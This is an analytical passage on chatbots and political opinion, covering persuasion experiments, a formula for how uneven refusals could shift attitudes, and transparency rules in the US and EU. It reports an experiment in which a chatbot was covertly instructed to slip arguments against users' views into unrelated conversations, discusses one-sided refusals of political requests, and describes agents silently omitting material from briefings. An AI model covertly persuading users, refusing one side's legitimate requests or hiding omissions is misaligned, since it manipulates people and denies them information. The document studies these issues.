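Two older experiments tested chatbots that weren't openly trying to persuade people. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 registered US voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. Nobody had told the models to take a side, yet the Democratic nominee's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. That change would equal about 2% of participants switching from the other candidate to the Democrat. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues gave models a liberal or conservative slant. Participants' opinions and budget decisions moved towards the slant, even when it went against their own party.

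Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They showed early on that a chatbot can influence people without campaigning, but their effect sizes are a poor guide to those of current products.

In a more recent pilot study (July 2026), Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 people to discuss social media's effect on mental health with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to a version that emphasised the benefits or one that gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.24) compared with the balanced one. About 0.10 remained three weeks later, and the effect was no longer detectable by nine weeks after the pilot.

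This is a good model of a hedged answer. A user who asks for the case for a policy but gets a balanced overview misses the difference in persuasive effect between the two, which was 0.17 standard deviations in this pilot. However, the researchers hadn't preregistered their analysis of the pilot, and its subject, social media, is less partisan than immigration or abortion.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

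The main experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence on how a chatbot's politics affect people in everyday use. The researchers emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a chatbot they had built with web search, voice conversations and other features of commercial products. People used it for at least several weeks, and in August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

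For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

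For the hidden persuasion, the chatbot was told to mention UBI in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. It was to do this only when a user raised a related topic, such as jobs, taxes or automation. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions on it and because it touches on many everyday topics.

Even so, after five weeks only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen any mention of UBI. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and suggestions for economic topics to discuss. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had seen at least one mention, but mentions occurred in only about 3.4% of conversations. Many of these mentions were also weakly argued. By a separate count, only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned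 side.

The final survey, which 2,566 people completed, asked three questions about UBI. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41), or 0.49 points.

Velez and colleagues also treated the question about a payment of $1,500 a month as an imaginary ballot proposal. Hidden persuasion changed support by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation changed it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). The effect of hidden persuasion may therefore be zero or large enough to decide a close referendum, but it was far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

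### Why hidden persuasion worked so poorly

The difference is partly due to how rare the messages were. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never encountered a real argument, the estimated effect on those who did doubled to 0.068 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.136). That is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The messages were also weak, because the chatbot wrote a median of only 54 words about UBI per conversation, in the middle of an answer about something else. In the open conversation, the median was 212 words and UBI was the only topic. This fits the British finding that much of the persuasion comes from factual claims, since two sentences can't include many of them.

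Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation minutes after it ended, whereas most of the hidden messages were days or weeks old. The effect of hidden persuasion was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had raised a relevant subject within 24 hours of the survey, and 0.059 among those who had raised one within seven days. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the people in each window selected themselves, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

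Not all of these explanations apply to refusals. A chatbot has to wait for an opening to slip in a hidden message, but it refuses only when the user has already raised the subject. The user is also paying attention and would often have received a full answer instead of two sentences. A missing answer could therefore easily matter more to that user than a hidden message does.

Conversations about politics are a small share of chatbot use, which still limits how many people a missing answer affects. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for late September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics and social issues more broadly accounted for about 5.75%. The estimate of reach should account for this rarity. For the effect per missed answer, 0.068 is the better figure to take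 from this experiment, because 0.034 is an average over everyone, including the 40% who never saw a message about UBI, and multiplying it by reach would count the rarity twice.

### When users suspect bias

All of these effects depend on people being willing to listen to the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people have a reason not to listen. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to change that belief.

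Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. A stronger version also discussed the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 after the mild warning and 0.86 after the strong one. The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28% (16% to 40%). The share of people who completely changed their minds fell from 34% to 22%.

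The true reduction may be somewhat larger than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a mistaken belief, and some of them would have agreed less when asked again even without a conversation. If part of the 1.20 points comes from this, the warning removed a larger share of the chatbot's effect.

People who saw the strong warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more. Afterwards, they also trusted AI chatbots slightly less (by 0.10 standard deviations) and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (by 0.20).

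A refusal could have a similar effect if the user takes it as a sign of bias. Suppose a chatbot refuses a conservative's request for arguments against a tax and then gives a good answer in favour of it. If the user now suspects that the chatbot is biased against conservatives, the second answer will persuade them less. The conservative side would lose one answer, but the other side's answer would also be weaker. Judging by this experiment, the weakening is probably the smaller effect, because it removes about a quarter of an answer's influence, while a refusal removes all of it. But the weakening applies to every later answer, so a single refusal that convinces the user of bias could help the conservative side overall.

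Most refusals are probably much weaker signals than these warnings, because they don't reveal which side the chatbot favours. The comparison fits better when a refusal becomes a news story, as Alexa's did, because the coverage then provides the warning.

### What voters gain from receiving answers

The experiments described so far tested chatbots that argued for a position. During the 2024 US election, another team built and tested a chatbot voter guide that only gave information, answering questions with data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of US elections. The team recruited 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. According to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), people who used the guide rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters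 of the other party.

In Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, the comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred. This makes the experiment particularly relevant, because those participants were in much the same position as users who look elsewhere after a chatbot refuses to answer. The people with the voter guide still did better, and they chose candidates who matched their own policy preferences more closely. This suggests that even users who replace a missing answer may lose something.

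Neither account gives the size of the differences, which makes the result less clear. The team also has an interest in a good result, because it is developing the idea further with a non-profit partner. A specialised guide with checked data may be more useful than a general chatbot, in which case people would lose less if the chatbot didn't answer. In the British trials described earlier, people learned about as much from searching the web as from talking to a chatbot.

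A chatbot's format may help voters understand the same information better. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot based on the state's official voter guide and others the usual digital version of the guide. Those with the chatbot did better on in-depth questions about the ballot propositions. If a chatbot refuses to answer, a user can find the same facts in the official guide but may understand the details less well.

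Voting advice can also change which party people prefer. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues studied voting advice applications, online quizzes that match users with parties, during the UK's 2024 general election. Using one moved people's party preferences towards the advice they received. If a chatbot readily gave advice that favoured one party but declined to give advice that favoured another, the second party would miss out on similar gains. These quizzes aren't chatbots, though, and their users chose to ask for advice.

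### From persuasion to a missing answer

For any particular answer, the effect of missing it is simply the effect of receiving it with the sign reversed. Active persuasion should nevertheless have a larger effect than a refusal in most cases, because the answers that chatbots refuse to give would rarely have been as forceful as those in the experiments. Some refused users also find a replacement, and those who already agree have little room to move. The experiments suggest different values for different kinds of missing answer:

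| Evidence | Immediate effect | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US vote intentions | 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points | Upper limit for a well-known candidate |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, one written message | 6.1 to 6.9 points on a 100-point scale | Upper limit for one answer about a policy |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | 0.36 SD | Upper limit for a long exchange about a little-known policy |
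| Velez and colleagues, one-sided or balanced chatbot | 0.17 SD | A balanced overview instead of the requested argument |
| Velez and colleagues, people reached by hidden persuasion | 0.07 SD | A few missing sentences in a longer answer |

The figures for candidates come from whole conversations. In the British study, a single message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, which would reduce the candidate figures to between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points. If a third to a half of that effect remained after a month, refusing to answer questions about a presidential candidate would lose that candidate 0.3 to 0.7 votes for every 100 people refused. This assumes that those people would otherwise have received a persuasive answer and that they found nothing to replace it, so the real number is probably lower.

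Repetition could weaken the rule that persuasion has the larger effect. An experimenter usually persuades people once, while a chatbot with a one-sided habit of refusing may withhold dozens of answers from the same person. Suppose each missing answer has an effect *e* and a share *r* of it remains by the time of the next one. If the effects simply add up, the total approaches

*e* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If one answer is missing each month and a third of its effect remains a month later, the total effect builds up to 1.5 times that of a single missing answer. With one missing each week and the same rate of decay, it builds up to a little over four times. But this calculation overstates the total, because the second answer on a subject often repeats the first. In the eight-week experiment, the people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings saw 2.4 times as many arguments about UBI as those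 with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. The weekly surveys also showed no build-up.

A refusal's average effect on a population can be tiny because most people never ask about the subject, but it can still matter if the few who do ask are all on one side or all undecided about the same ballot measure. In the persuasion experiments, Massachusetts voters without strong views on psychedelics changed their views far more than Americans choosing between Harris and Trump. A chatbot that explained one side of such a measure but refused to explain the other could plausibly influence its users more than a persuasive chatbot influences voters in a presidential race.

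Losing trust in a chatbot makes its remaining answers less persuasive, as the bias warnings did, and may also lead people to stop using it. In the eight-week experiment, people who encountered the hidden persuasion were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. Someone who gives up on a chatbot after a refusal misses the answers it would have given to later questions. This could help or hurt the refused side, depending on what those answers would have been and where the person goes instead.

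Researchers could test the whole inference by running an ordinary persuasion experiment with an added group whose questions the chatbot refuses to answer. Participants would choose a political question themselves, and researchers would randomly assign the chatbot to answer it fully, hedge or refuse. Participants could then search the web for as long as they liked before reporting their views, and would report them again a month later. No known study has done this, so every value in the table is still an estimate of the effect of refusals based on the effect of answers.

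## Calculating the effect on a whole population

Multiplying the four links gives a rough estimate of how far uneven refusals could move average opinion:

average shift = reach × refusal gap × unreplaced share × effect per missed answer

If attitudes are measured on a scale from 0 to 100, the inputs below give a result between 0.0024 and 0.256 points on that scale. The formula is only an illustration that nobody has tested against real data. It is useful mainly for seeing which inputs matter most and for checking whether a claim about chatbots and elections is plausible.

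### What the formula assumes

The formula gives the right answer only if all of the following are true:

- Everyone reached asks the chatbot exactly once for the case for the side it refuses more often. If only half of them want that side's case, the result halves.
- Missing an answer moves a person as far as receiving it would have, in the opposite direction.
- Refused users don't react in any other way, such as by trusting the chatbot less or complaining about it online.
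- The people who don't look elsewhere are no easier or harder to persuade than the people who do.

The last assumption is probably wrong, which could change the result a lot. Suppose half of the refused users follow politics closely. Of these, 20% fail to find the answer elsewhere, and the answer would have moved them by 1 point. The other half pay little attention to politics. Of these, 80% fail to find the answer, and it would have moved them by 7 points. The averages are 50% and 4 points, so the formula gives 2 points per refused user, but the true figure is 2.9. If the 1-point and 7-point effects were swapped, making the attentive users easier to persuade, the true figure would be 1.1.

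### A low case and a high case

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Refusal gap | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Unreplaced share | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Effect per missed answer | 3 points | 4 points |
| Average shift | 0.0024 points | 0.256 points |

The low value for reach comes from Pew's October 2026 survey of 5,273 adults, covered in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*. The high value is the top of the range that the Algorithms+Elections Project cites. Both surveys count any election question, including where to vote, so fewer people will have asked something that a chatbot might refuse to answer. Caucusai reports a figure between the two, 15%, which is the share who planned to get political information from chatbots in a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters.

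The 2-point gap is a guess. Anthropic found overall refusal rates between almost zero and 9% in its November 2025 test, and a model that refuses 3% of requests could easily have a gap of 2 points or none. A 2-point gap may be too high for ordinary political conversation. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that refusals were rare across 13 models, and that none refused when users gave a political opinion without saying who they were.

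The Oversight Board found the 20-point gap between countries with permissive speech laws and countries with restrictive ones, not between political parties. No known audit has found a gap that large between requests from the American left and right across a broad range of topics. The high case therefore assumes that chatbots treat one party the way they treat the rulers of Thailand or Saudi Arabia.

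No study has measured the unreplaced share. The low case uses 0.5, the top of the plausible range for complete refusals of questions that users care about. The high case uses 0.8, which better suits writing tasks or hedged answers that users don't recognise as incomplete.

The effects of 3 and 4 points are based on persuasive conversations in Lin and colleagues' US experiment, used here as a proxy for missing answers. Both are high for a single ordinary answer about a well-known candidate, but they could be too low for one about an unfamiliar ballot measure.

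The high result is 107 times the low one. The refusal gap contributes a factor of 10, reach a factor of 5, the unreplaced share 1.6 and the effect per missed answer 1.3. The small factors for the last two links make them look better understood than they are. If the unreplaced share could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, it would contribute a factor of 8, nearly as much as the refusal gap. But the refusal gap is much easier to measure, so it is the best one to measure first.

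### How large a gap would have to be

The formula also works backwards. To find the gap that would produce a given shift, divide the shift by the other three inputs. For a shift of 0.1 points, with the 21% reach that Labow reports, an unreplaced share of 0.5 and an effect of 4 points, this gives

0.1 ÷ (0.21 × 0.5 × 4) ≈ 0.24

The chatbot would therefore have to refuse one side about 24 percentage points more often than the other. With a reach of 8%, the gap would have to be about 63 points.

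A gap of 24 points would be easy to notice. The gap can't exceed twice the overall refusal rate, so the chatbot would have to refuse at least 12% of all prompts. Among the models in the Anthropic results described earlier, only Claude Mythos Preview refused that many, and Anthropic said the model's refusals were similar across political perspectives. Uneven refusals by current models are therefore unlikely to shift average opinion across political topics by even a tenth of a point, but they could do so on a single topic where a model refuses far more often.

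### From attitude points to votes

An average shift of 0.256 points on a scale from one candidate to the other can change many votes or hardly any, depending mostly on how many people started near the middle. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 will still vote for the same candidate. The shift therefore doesn't mean that 0.256% of people change their vote.

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation about universal basic income (UBI) moved attitudes by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and support for the imaginary ballot proposal by 21 percentage points. Each point of attitude change on the 100-point scale therefore came with about 1.7 percentage points of support. The ratio is probably lower in a presidential race, because fewer voters are undecided.

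Suppose, for simplicity, that each one-point shift in attitude makes one voter in 100 switch sides. Each switch changes the margin by two votes. Two very close American election results give a sense of scale, although chatbots played no part in either.

In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. In the low case, about 140 voters would have switched. That would have moved the margin by fewer than 300 votes, too few to change the winner even in an election this close.

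In 2020, Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of 5 million. In the high case, about 12,800 voters would switch, which would change the margin by about 25,600 votes and could have reversed the result. But the high case assumes that every chatbot refuses the same party 20 percentage points more often, and that the full effect lasts until election day.

### What could make the total larger

The formula counts one request per person, but many people ask about politics repeatedly. If ten missed answers had ten times the effect of one, the high case would rise to 2.56 points. The evidence on whether effects add up is mixed. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content can produce increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. In the eight-week experiment, however, the participants with the most opportunities for hidden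 persuasion were no more persuaded than those with the fewest. Neither study tested refusals. Missing answers on ten different subjects probably has a larger effect than missing the same argument ten times.

The total effect could also grow if many products use the same model. The Oversight Board warns that a model's refusals could suppress expression in every product built on it. The refusals would reach more people, because people may use such a product without thinking of it as a chatbot. The refused answers would also be harder to find elsewhere. Suppose that out of every 100 users who are refused an answer, 50 find it elsewhere, 30 of them by asking another chatbot. If that chatbot runs on the same model and also refuses, the number left without an answer rises from 50 to 80, and the total effect rises by 60%.

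*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* examines the similar effect of encountering the same bias on several online platforms. It is part of the same series of studies as the 2015 search engine experiments.

A national average can also hide a large effect on one group. Timoneda had users with different political identities ask models about Catalan independence. One model answered 56% of questions from strong supporters of Spanish unity but only 5% from strong supporters of independence. It answered 7% of questions from undecided users, who are presumably the easiest to persuade. Claude, however, refused at least 97% of the time for every identity.

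The 51-point difference is between users, but the formula needs the gap between requests for the two sides' arguments, so the figure can't be used there directly. It does show how large differences can be on a single regional issue. Catalonia has about a sixth of Spain's population, so a shift of 0.3 points there would appear as only 0.05 points in a Spanish average. In a regional election or a referendum, the 0.3-point shift would be the relevant figure.

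However, few people ask about any one subject. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.7% of conversations were about the war in Iran, 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. A chatbot that refused every request about abortion would have affected one conversation in 2,500. Reach for a single topic is therefore usually far below 8%, unless that topic is dominating the news.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for users, could make refusals harder to notice. Suppose someone asks an agent to research a ballot measure and write a briefing. If the model declines to summarise one campaign's material, the agent may leave it out and deliver a briefing that looks complete. The user would then have no reason to search further, and the unreplaced share could approach 1. But an agent can also try a second source or model after a refusal, which many people wouldn't bother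 to do. No known study has measured which happens more often.

### What could make it smaller

Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. Suppose ChatGPT refused right-leaning requests 5 points more often, and Gemini refused left-leaning requests 5 points more often. In Pew's February survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 24% used Gemini. If those were the only two chatbots and people used them equally often, the combined gap would be about 1.5 points. Such cancellation seems plausible for party politics, since Zilinsky's audit of voting advice found models with partisan gaps in both directions. It is less likely for foreign governments. The Oversight Board reports that models consistently refused more often for restrictive jurisdictions, and that a few had almost no gap but none had a sizeable one in the other direction.

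Persuasion also fades, and in the studies that followed people for a month, roughly a third of the effect remained. If the effect of missed answers fades at the same rate, the high case falls from 0.256 points to about 0.085 for refusals a month before the vote. About 4,300 voters would then switch in Georgia, changing the margin by about 8,500 votes, which is not enough to reverse the result.

Backlash could also offset some of the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a strong warning about bias made a chatbot 28% less persuasive. If a refusal convinced a user that the chatbot was biased and had the same effect as that warning, four later answers favouring the other side would together lose slightly more persuasive power than the one missing answer would have had. Most refusals are weaker signals of bias than the warning, so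 backlash probably rarely offsets the whole effect.

Replacement may be much more common than either case assumes. In the survey that caucusai describes, 68% of respondents said they were likely to learn about candidates from news articles, more than four times the share who planned to use chatbots for political information. Many users who are refused will therefore come across the main arguments without looking for them. The high case falls to 0.032 points if the unreplaced share is 0.1.

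The people who ask chatbots about politics may also be unusually hard to persuade. Velez and colleagues point out that these people are probably the most politically engaged users, whose attitudes tend to be the most stable.

### The same calculation for slanted answers

To apply the formula to slanted answers, replace the refusal gap with the net share of slanted answers, meaning the share that favours one side minus the share that favours the other. The low case then becomes

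0.08 × 0.20 × 0.9 × 1 point = 0.0144 points

Reach stays the same. The net share of 20% is a cautious choice. The Washington Post found that 7% to 80% of the answers from the major models it tested gave only left-leaning arguments, though its 30-word limit probably exaggerated the slant. The unreplaced share rises to 0.9 because a slanted answer looks complete.

The effect per answer falls from 3 points to 1, since a slanted answer still gives the user some of what they asked for. Reducing it to a third seems reasonable given the results of Velez and colleagues. In their pilot, the one-sided chatbot had about half the effect of the open conversation, and the hidden persuasion had about a fifth of that effect among the people it reached.

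The result is six times the low case for refusals, even though each slanted answer has less effect than a refusal. With these inputs, slanted answers have the larger total effect once their net share exceeds 3.3%. In the high case, with an effect of 1.33 points per slanted answer, the net share would have to exceed 53%. So refusals could matter more if one side faced a 20-point gap, but with gaps of only a few points, slanted answers probably have the larger effect.

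This comparison applies only when the slant is in the same direction for everyone. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's memory moves answers towards the user's own party, most of all on questions about the news. If there were as many Democrats as Republicans and both were equally affected, the average shift would be zero even as the two groups moved further apart. The formula measures only the average, so a researcher interested in polarisation would have to calculate the shift for each party's supporters separately.

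### An experiment that could replace the guesses

Researchers could randomly assign real users to chatbots with different refusal rates and then compare their political attitudes. The main obstacle is the number of people needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

participants. In the UBI experiment, 0.49 points on the five-point scale were equal to 0.36 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 34 points on a 100-point scale. Detecting the high case of 0.256 points would then take about 280,000 people per group. The low case would take more than 3 billion per group.

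Measuring attitudes before the experiment greatly reduces the number of people needed. Velez and colleagues did this repeatedly, and judging by the precision of their estimates, adjusting for participants' earlier answers and other characteristics removed about 80% of the random variation. The same reduction would lower the number needed for the high case to about 55,000 people per group. But they sent almost 5 million invitations to get 2,566 completed final surveys. At that rate, two groups of 55,000 would take more than 200 million invitations.

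A more practical experiment would include only people who ask a political question, because such questions are rare. Of the 202,521 conversations on the researchers' platform during the eight weeks, 1,501 concerned the midterm elections, fewer than one for every two participants. If researchers assigned refusal rates to everyone at the start, many people would never send a request that the chatbot could refuse.

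Participants in the experiment would complete a survey of their political views and then use the chatbot normally for several weeks. The first time a participant asked for one side's arguments, the software would randomly assign the chatbot to answer or refuse. Refusals would be equally likely for both sides, so that the experiment didn't favour a party. With participants' consent, a browser extension would record whether they searched elsewhere, and the researchers would survey them again a day and a month later.

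With the low case's inputs, a refusal would move these people by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points on average. Detecting that would take about 1,600 people per group after adjusting for earlier attitudes, or about 2,000 to allow for a fifth dropping out. The two larger groups would total about 4,000 people, compared with 3,160 in the experiment on hidden persuasion, and the researchers would have to recruit many more to find enough who asked. The result would replace the two least certain inputs, the unreplaced share and the effect per missed answer, with one measured number.

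The same experiment could not detect the effect of realistic refusal rates. If one group met refusals 10 percentage points more often than another, the expected difference would be only 0.15 points, and each group would need about 160,000 people. Only a developer with millions of users could run a test that large. It would have to ask users for permission and survey them about their politics, because refusal logs don't record whether anyone changed their mind.

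## Writing transparency requirements for refusals

Developers could show how large their refusal gaps are by publishing a refusal rate for each political side. No known law in the United States or the European Union requires this, although some rules could indirectly lead to the figures being disclosed.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Could it reveal a refusal gap? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on "woke AI" and the guidance under it | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Yes, if an agency asks, but only to that agency |
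| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, including ChatGPT from January 2027 | Yes, through risk assessments or researchers' requests, but nothing requires the figure |
| Code of practice under the EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that sign it | Probably not |
| California and New York laws on frontier AI | Developers of the most advanced models | No |

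### Federal purchasing rules in the US

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", models should be nonpartisan, and developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless a user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

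The rule against partisan judgments includes the word "intentionally", so a gap in refusals that came from training data or an outdated list of names would probably not break it. An agency could still argue that a model with a large gap isn't a neutral tool, whatever its developer intended.

The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, user resources such as tutorials, and a way for users to report biased outputs. It does not require any of these to include a refusal rate.

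An agency that wants more can ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and the guidance gives paired prompts on political topics as an example. It can also ask which types of output the filters restrict, how the system prompt handles contested questions, and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's rules. No other US rule comes as close to addressing refusal gaps. But agencies don't have to ask these extra questions, the vendor runs the tests, and the answers go to the agency rather than the public.

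Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which it tells agencies to amend only where practicable. The guidance does allow some enforcement, though, because it tells agencies to make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares this approach to how the government treats high-risk contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) has since written the principles into its own purchasing instructions.

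The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. A bill in Congress, H.R. 5315, would put similar rules into law. According to congress.wiki (2025), Representative Harriet Hageman introduced it in September 2025, and it went to a House committee.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

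Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) will require OpenAI to assess the risks from the design, functioning and use of its service at least once a year. These include any actual or foreseeable negative effects on freedom of expression and information, civic discourse and elections, whether or not anyone intended them. An accidental refusal gap could count as a risk under the Act even if it didn't breach the US order. But the Act doesn't prescribe a test, so OpenAI could complete an assessment without measuring refusals by political side.

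It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) interprets it as covering the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search are only some of its users, and says the chat function might still count as a "related system" that OpenAI would also have to assess. If it doesn't, the rules might not cover requests for persuasive essays that ChatGPT handles without searching the web. That would be a serious gap, because chatbots seem to treat the two sides least equally on such requests.

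Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued earlier that year, in *Between search and platform*, for treating ChatGPT as a mixture of a search engine and a platform. The Commission also calls it a hybrid service but designated it only as a search engine.

The DSA's data access rules may prove more useful than its risk assessments. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request internal data to study risks to the public, and other researchers can collect publicly accessible data from the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch is already using the first route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. From January, a vetted researcher could ask OpenAI for refusal counts by topic, country and week. OpenAI might dispute whether requests outside the search function qualify.

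The European Commission also published recommendations for elections before the designation, in *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). They advise companies to show during campaigns that their moderation does not affect the equality of candidates, but they also recommend prompt filters to stop people from misusing generative AI in elections. Such a filter could easily produce a refusal gap, for example by reacting to one party's usual vocabulary. The guidelines partly address this problem by advising companies to test their safeguards for unintended effects, for example by giving different users different versions. A company could use the same method to check whether a new election filter blocks one party's supporters more often.

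The Act's record on elections gives little reason to expect much from self-assessment. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* calls the picture from elections in Romania, Germany and Poland "sobering". Companies assess their own risks, and the system depends on outsiders having enough information to check those assessments. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that nobody can define or measure a risk to "civic discourse" without making value judgements. A regulator and a developer could therefore agree that there is a gap of 2 points but disagree about whether it is a risk.

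### The AI Act's code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the services built on them. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show they comply. *LLM Civic Discourse* suggests that its rules on transparency and risk could be relevant to political discussion, especially when someone deliberately uses a model to undermine democratic processes.

That focus makes the code a poor fit for refusals. A regulator worried about political manipulation will check whether a model agrees to write propaganda, and will tend to count a refusal as a success. A model that refused to write propaganda for only one party could then look partly safe instead of biased. The code could still help if developers had to document how they tested political requests, but it doesn't appear to require them to report refusal rates for each political side.

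### State laws and bills

Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* proposed an unusually direct ban on political bias in AI. It would have prohibited systems that intentionally cause "political viewpoint discrimination", which means limiting what people can express or receive solely because of their politics. This would cover a chatbot that a developer had instructed to refuse conservatives. Another clause, which didn't mention intent, would have barred online services from using AI to restrict users based on their political speech.

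The version the governor signed seems to have dropped these clauses. *Texas governor signs responsible AI governance act*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, lists a ban on AI systems whose "sole intent" is to infringe constitutional rights. Hardly any refusal gap would meet that standard, because developers nearly always have another purpose, such as avoiding hate speech.

In early 2026, the Idaho House passed a bill that would limit state agencies to language models that follow the federal order's two principles. StateScoop's *Idaho lawmakers consider banning pro-DEI chatbots inside state government* reports that two Republican legislators asked how anyone could tell whether a model complied. The sponsor had no clear answer, and both legislators still voted for the bill.

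*LLM Civic Discourse* describes the California and New York laws on frontier AI as focused on security risks. Gluck and Fryc's tracker of chatbot laws has categories for reminders that the user is talking to a machine, disclaimers on professional advice, and reports to attorneys general or the public. A state could add refusal rates to such reports without creating a new reporting system.

It might then face a challenge from the federal government. A second executive order, from December 2025, directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with federal policy. According to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*, the White House also wrote to Utah legislators in February 2026, calling their AI transparency bill "unfixable".

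### The Oversight Board's recommendations

The most detailed proposals on refusals come from the Oversight Board, which published them in July 2026 with its test of political criticism. The Board has no authority over AI companies in general, and even Meta has to respond to its policy recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them. The Board bases its proposals on the UN's guiding principles for business, under which companies should look for ways to respect human rights when governments make conflicting demands.

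Its main concern is government pressure. The Board wants developers to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output. These disclosures should cover training, fine-tuning and any review before release, and continue in regular reports afterwards. Developers should also publish a policy on how they handle demands that conflict with international human rights law. They could follow the example of some social media companies, which comply with a restrictive law by blocking a post only in the country where the law applies. A chatbot could similarly refuse requests to mock the Thai king only when they come from users in Thailand.

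The Board also wants users to get a clear and specific notice when a restriction influences an answer, not just when it causes a refusal. The notice should identify the restriction and the jurisdiction it comes from, and should cover company policies and informal government pressure as well as laws. Such a notice would be especially useful to people who receive a hedged answer.

For unintended gaps, the recommendation is that developers "identify, report and remedy" cases in which models have learned to imitate restrictive speech laws. They would look for these cases at every stage, from selecting training data to designing the product. They should also pass on what they know to the businesses and governments that build on their models, for example in system cards.

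These proposals would reveal more about deliberate restrictions than accidental ones. A developer could truthfully report receiving no government requests even if its model refused to criticise restrictive governments far more often than permissive ones. The Board's recommendation on unintended restrictions doesn't specify a test or a number to publish, and it would work much better with a standard measurement.

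### What developers could disclose

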